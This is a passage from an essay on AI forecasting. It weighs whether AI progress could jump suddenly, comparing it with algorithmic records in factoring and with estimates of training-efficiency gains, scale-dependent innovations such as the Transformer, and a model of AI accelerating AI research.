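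The second premise is more doubtful. Factoring and SAT are narrow, exactly defined problems, and specialists have spent decades refining algorithms for them. AI research is younger, and its biggest advances have sometimes come from fairly simple new designs. Younger parts of computer science might therefore be a better comparison. Problems with long, clean records are also a biased sample. If someone had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers in 1985, nobody would now have half a century of factoring records to study.

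However, much of machine learning also consists of small improvements that accumulate, so AI progress may resemble progress in chess or SAT in this respect, even if it differs in others. Imperfect comparisons can still be useful, since a forecaster who knows how several fields progressed should do better than one who dismisses each of them for being different from AI.

Progress can also be both smooth and fast, so even a sound argument would not show that people will have time to react. Grace notes that capable AI could attract far more investment, and that some AI systems could be more productive researchers than people. She therefore does not treat past rates of improvement as a reliable guide to progress after AI reaches human level.

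### AI Impacts' conclusion

AI Impacts considered technology in general rather than algorithms, and said large discontinuities are extremely rare. It found no convincing argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to be an exception, but called the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

One of those arguments is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. Another argument is that a small technical improvement could cross a threshold where its value rises sharply. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, so a jump in speed need not be a jump in value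 for money.

The reply about thresholds works only if people know where the threshold is. RSA users know their key length, so an attacker can work out what breaking a key would be worth and how much to spend. AI companies have no comparable number for how capable a system must be before it can, say, replace most researchers.

When AI Impacts called jumps of more than ten years' progress rare, it had verified only about five. Its later study found jumps of that size in 20 of 38 trends. Even allowing for how the group chose those trends, calling the chance of such a jump "extremely low" now looks too confident.

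### How fast AI training has become more efficient

Recent AI provides more direct evidence. Researchers estimate how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, which resembles measuring the cost of factoring a number of fixed size. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, compares four estimates:

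| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times |
| Training language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times |

Three of the estimates look close, but their margins of error are wide. The estimate of 2.7, from Ho and colleagues' analysis of 231 models, has a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, two to six times a year, and attributes it to a 2024 study.

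Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less training computation. The reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but there are few examples and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Tadepalli also cites yearly falls by a factor of 9 to 900 in the price of using a model of fixed capability. Those falls reflect cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge, as well as better algorithms.

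*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post whose writer disclaims any expertise in the subject, argues that even the estimates that agree measure different things. The cost of running a model falls largely because of distillation, in which companies train small models on the output of larger ones, so the savings depend on someone continuing to build better large models. The post estimates that, excluding the adoption of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), gains in the core training algorithm since 2018 are probably less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year.

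Estimates can also count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them cuts the share of capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore the share to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. The post suggests that such double counting may explain part of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

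A single rate of progress can combine several kinds of improvement, as one of the post's examples shows. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. By early 2026 a program called nanochat could train, for $73, a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The writer's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of six, better learning algorithms five, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better training data eight. That would mean the algorithms improved by only about 26% a year.

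### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the gains to particular changes. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much computation each one saved. Most saved less than half the computation. Combining the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient at a small scale, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

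Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One is the Transformer, introduced in 2017. The other is a 2022 correction to how developers divided computation between making models larger and training them on more data. The old and new rules gave similar results within the range of the earlier experiments and diverged only for larger models.

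| Source of gain | Estimated gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Corrected balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how well the LSTMs were set up. An earlier version of the calculation, which Tadepalli cites, gave a 6,930-fold total, about twice the current total. Neither total accounts for all of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may explain some of the rest.

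The number field sieve followed the same pattern. Its calculated advantage over the quadratic sieve grew about 200-fold as record factorizations went from 130 digits in 1996 to 250 digits in 2020. Someone using the quadratic sieve as the baseline would have measured a gain of about 25% a year from this increase in size, while someone using the number field sieve itself would have measured none.

Gundlach and colleagues found this problem in AI too. They considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique that runs only part of the model at a time. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly gain against that baseline is zero. A steady rate of algorithmic progress can therefore come from growing budgets and one old discovery, and it might stop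 if budgets stopped growing.

The number field sieve is slower than the quadratic sieve below roughly 100 digits, but the Transformer was already more efficient than the LSTM at the smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested, so any crossover between them is below that range. The 2022 correction is closer to the factoring case, since it made little difference until models became large. According to the February 2026 post, researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. That fits the reply that breakthroughs tend to come before or near the size where they become useful, which keeps performance smooth.

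Whether the Transformer was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with, as with RSA-250. Ho and colleagues credit the switch to it with a 60-fold efficiency gain, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate 77-fold at the scale of 2017. If efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, a 60-fold gain equals about four years of progress, though that trend includes the Transformer's own contribution. Against the 9% a year that comes from changes that don't depend on scale, it equals more than 40 years. But performance also depends on how much computation developers use, which grew about 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Compared with the growth in computation and efficiency together, the gain equals less than two years of progress. The largest known improvement in training efficiency could therefore be a jump in algorithms but far too small to be one in overall performance.

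Gains that grow with scale also give less warning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a very valuable change may look modest in small experiments, and that some changes might make small models worse but large ones better. Testing at several sizes gives more warning. The Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 times between two levels of performance in their own small experiments, a sign that it would be larger at full scale.

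### When AI improves AI

AI could also progress suddenly if AI systems sped up AI research, producing better systems that sped it up further. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might look like one. The group was unconvinced by this argument for sudden progress because feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate, but said a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its mind.

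Tadepalli's paper, published in October 2026, presents such a model. Tadepalli uses it to examine whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing. For that to happen, AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck. It must also do those tasks more efficiently, so that the same computers supply more research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must yield more than one doubling of efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

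Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training runs and experiments, which could slow progress.

The result depends heavily on which efficiency estimate is right. Tadepalli divides the yearly efficiency gain by the growth in research staff, both on a logarithmic scale. The three higher estimates in his table give ratios between 1.07 and 1.36, just above the threshold of one. The estimate that excludes scale-dependent gains gives about 0.1. He gives that estimate a weight of one-sixth, but it arguably deserves more, because his model holds computing fixed and the gains it excludes grew with computing. The same doubt applies to the highest estimate if distillation depends on learning from ever larger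 models.

The low estimate could also be out of date, since Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023. They leave out models trained to reason at length before answering, a change they cite as worth about a tenfold increase in training computation, though such models cost more to run. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress kept accelerating 85% of the time when efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth of its range, and never when it was in the slowest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.
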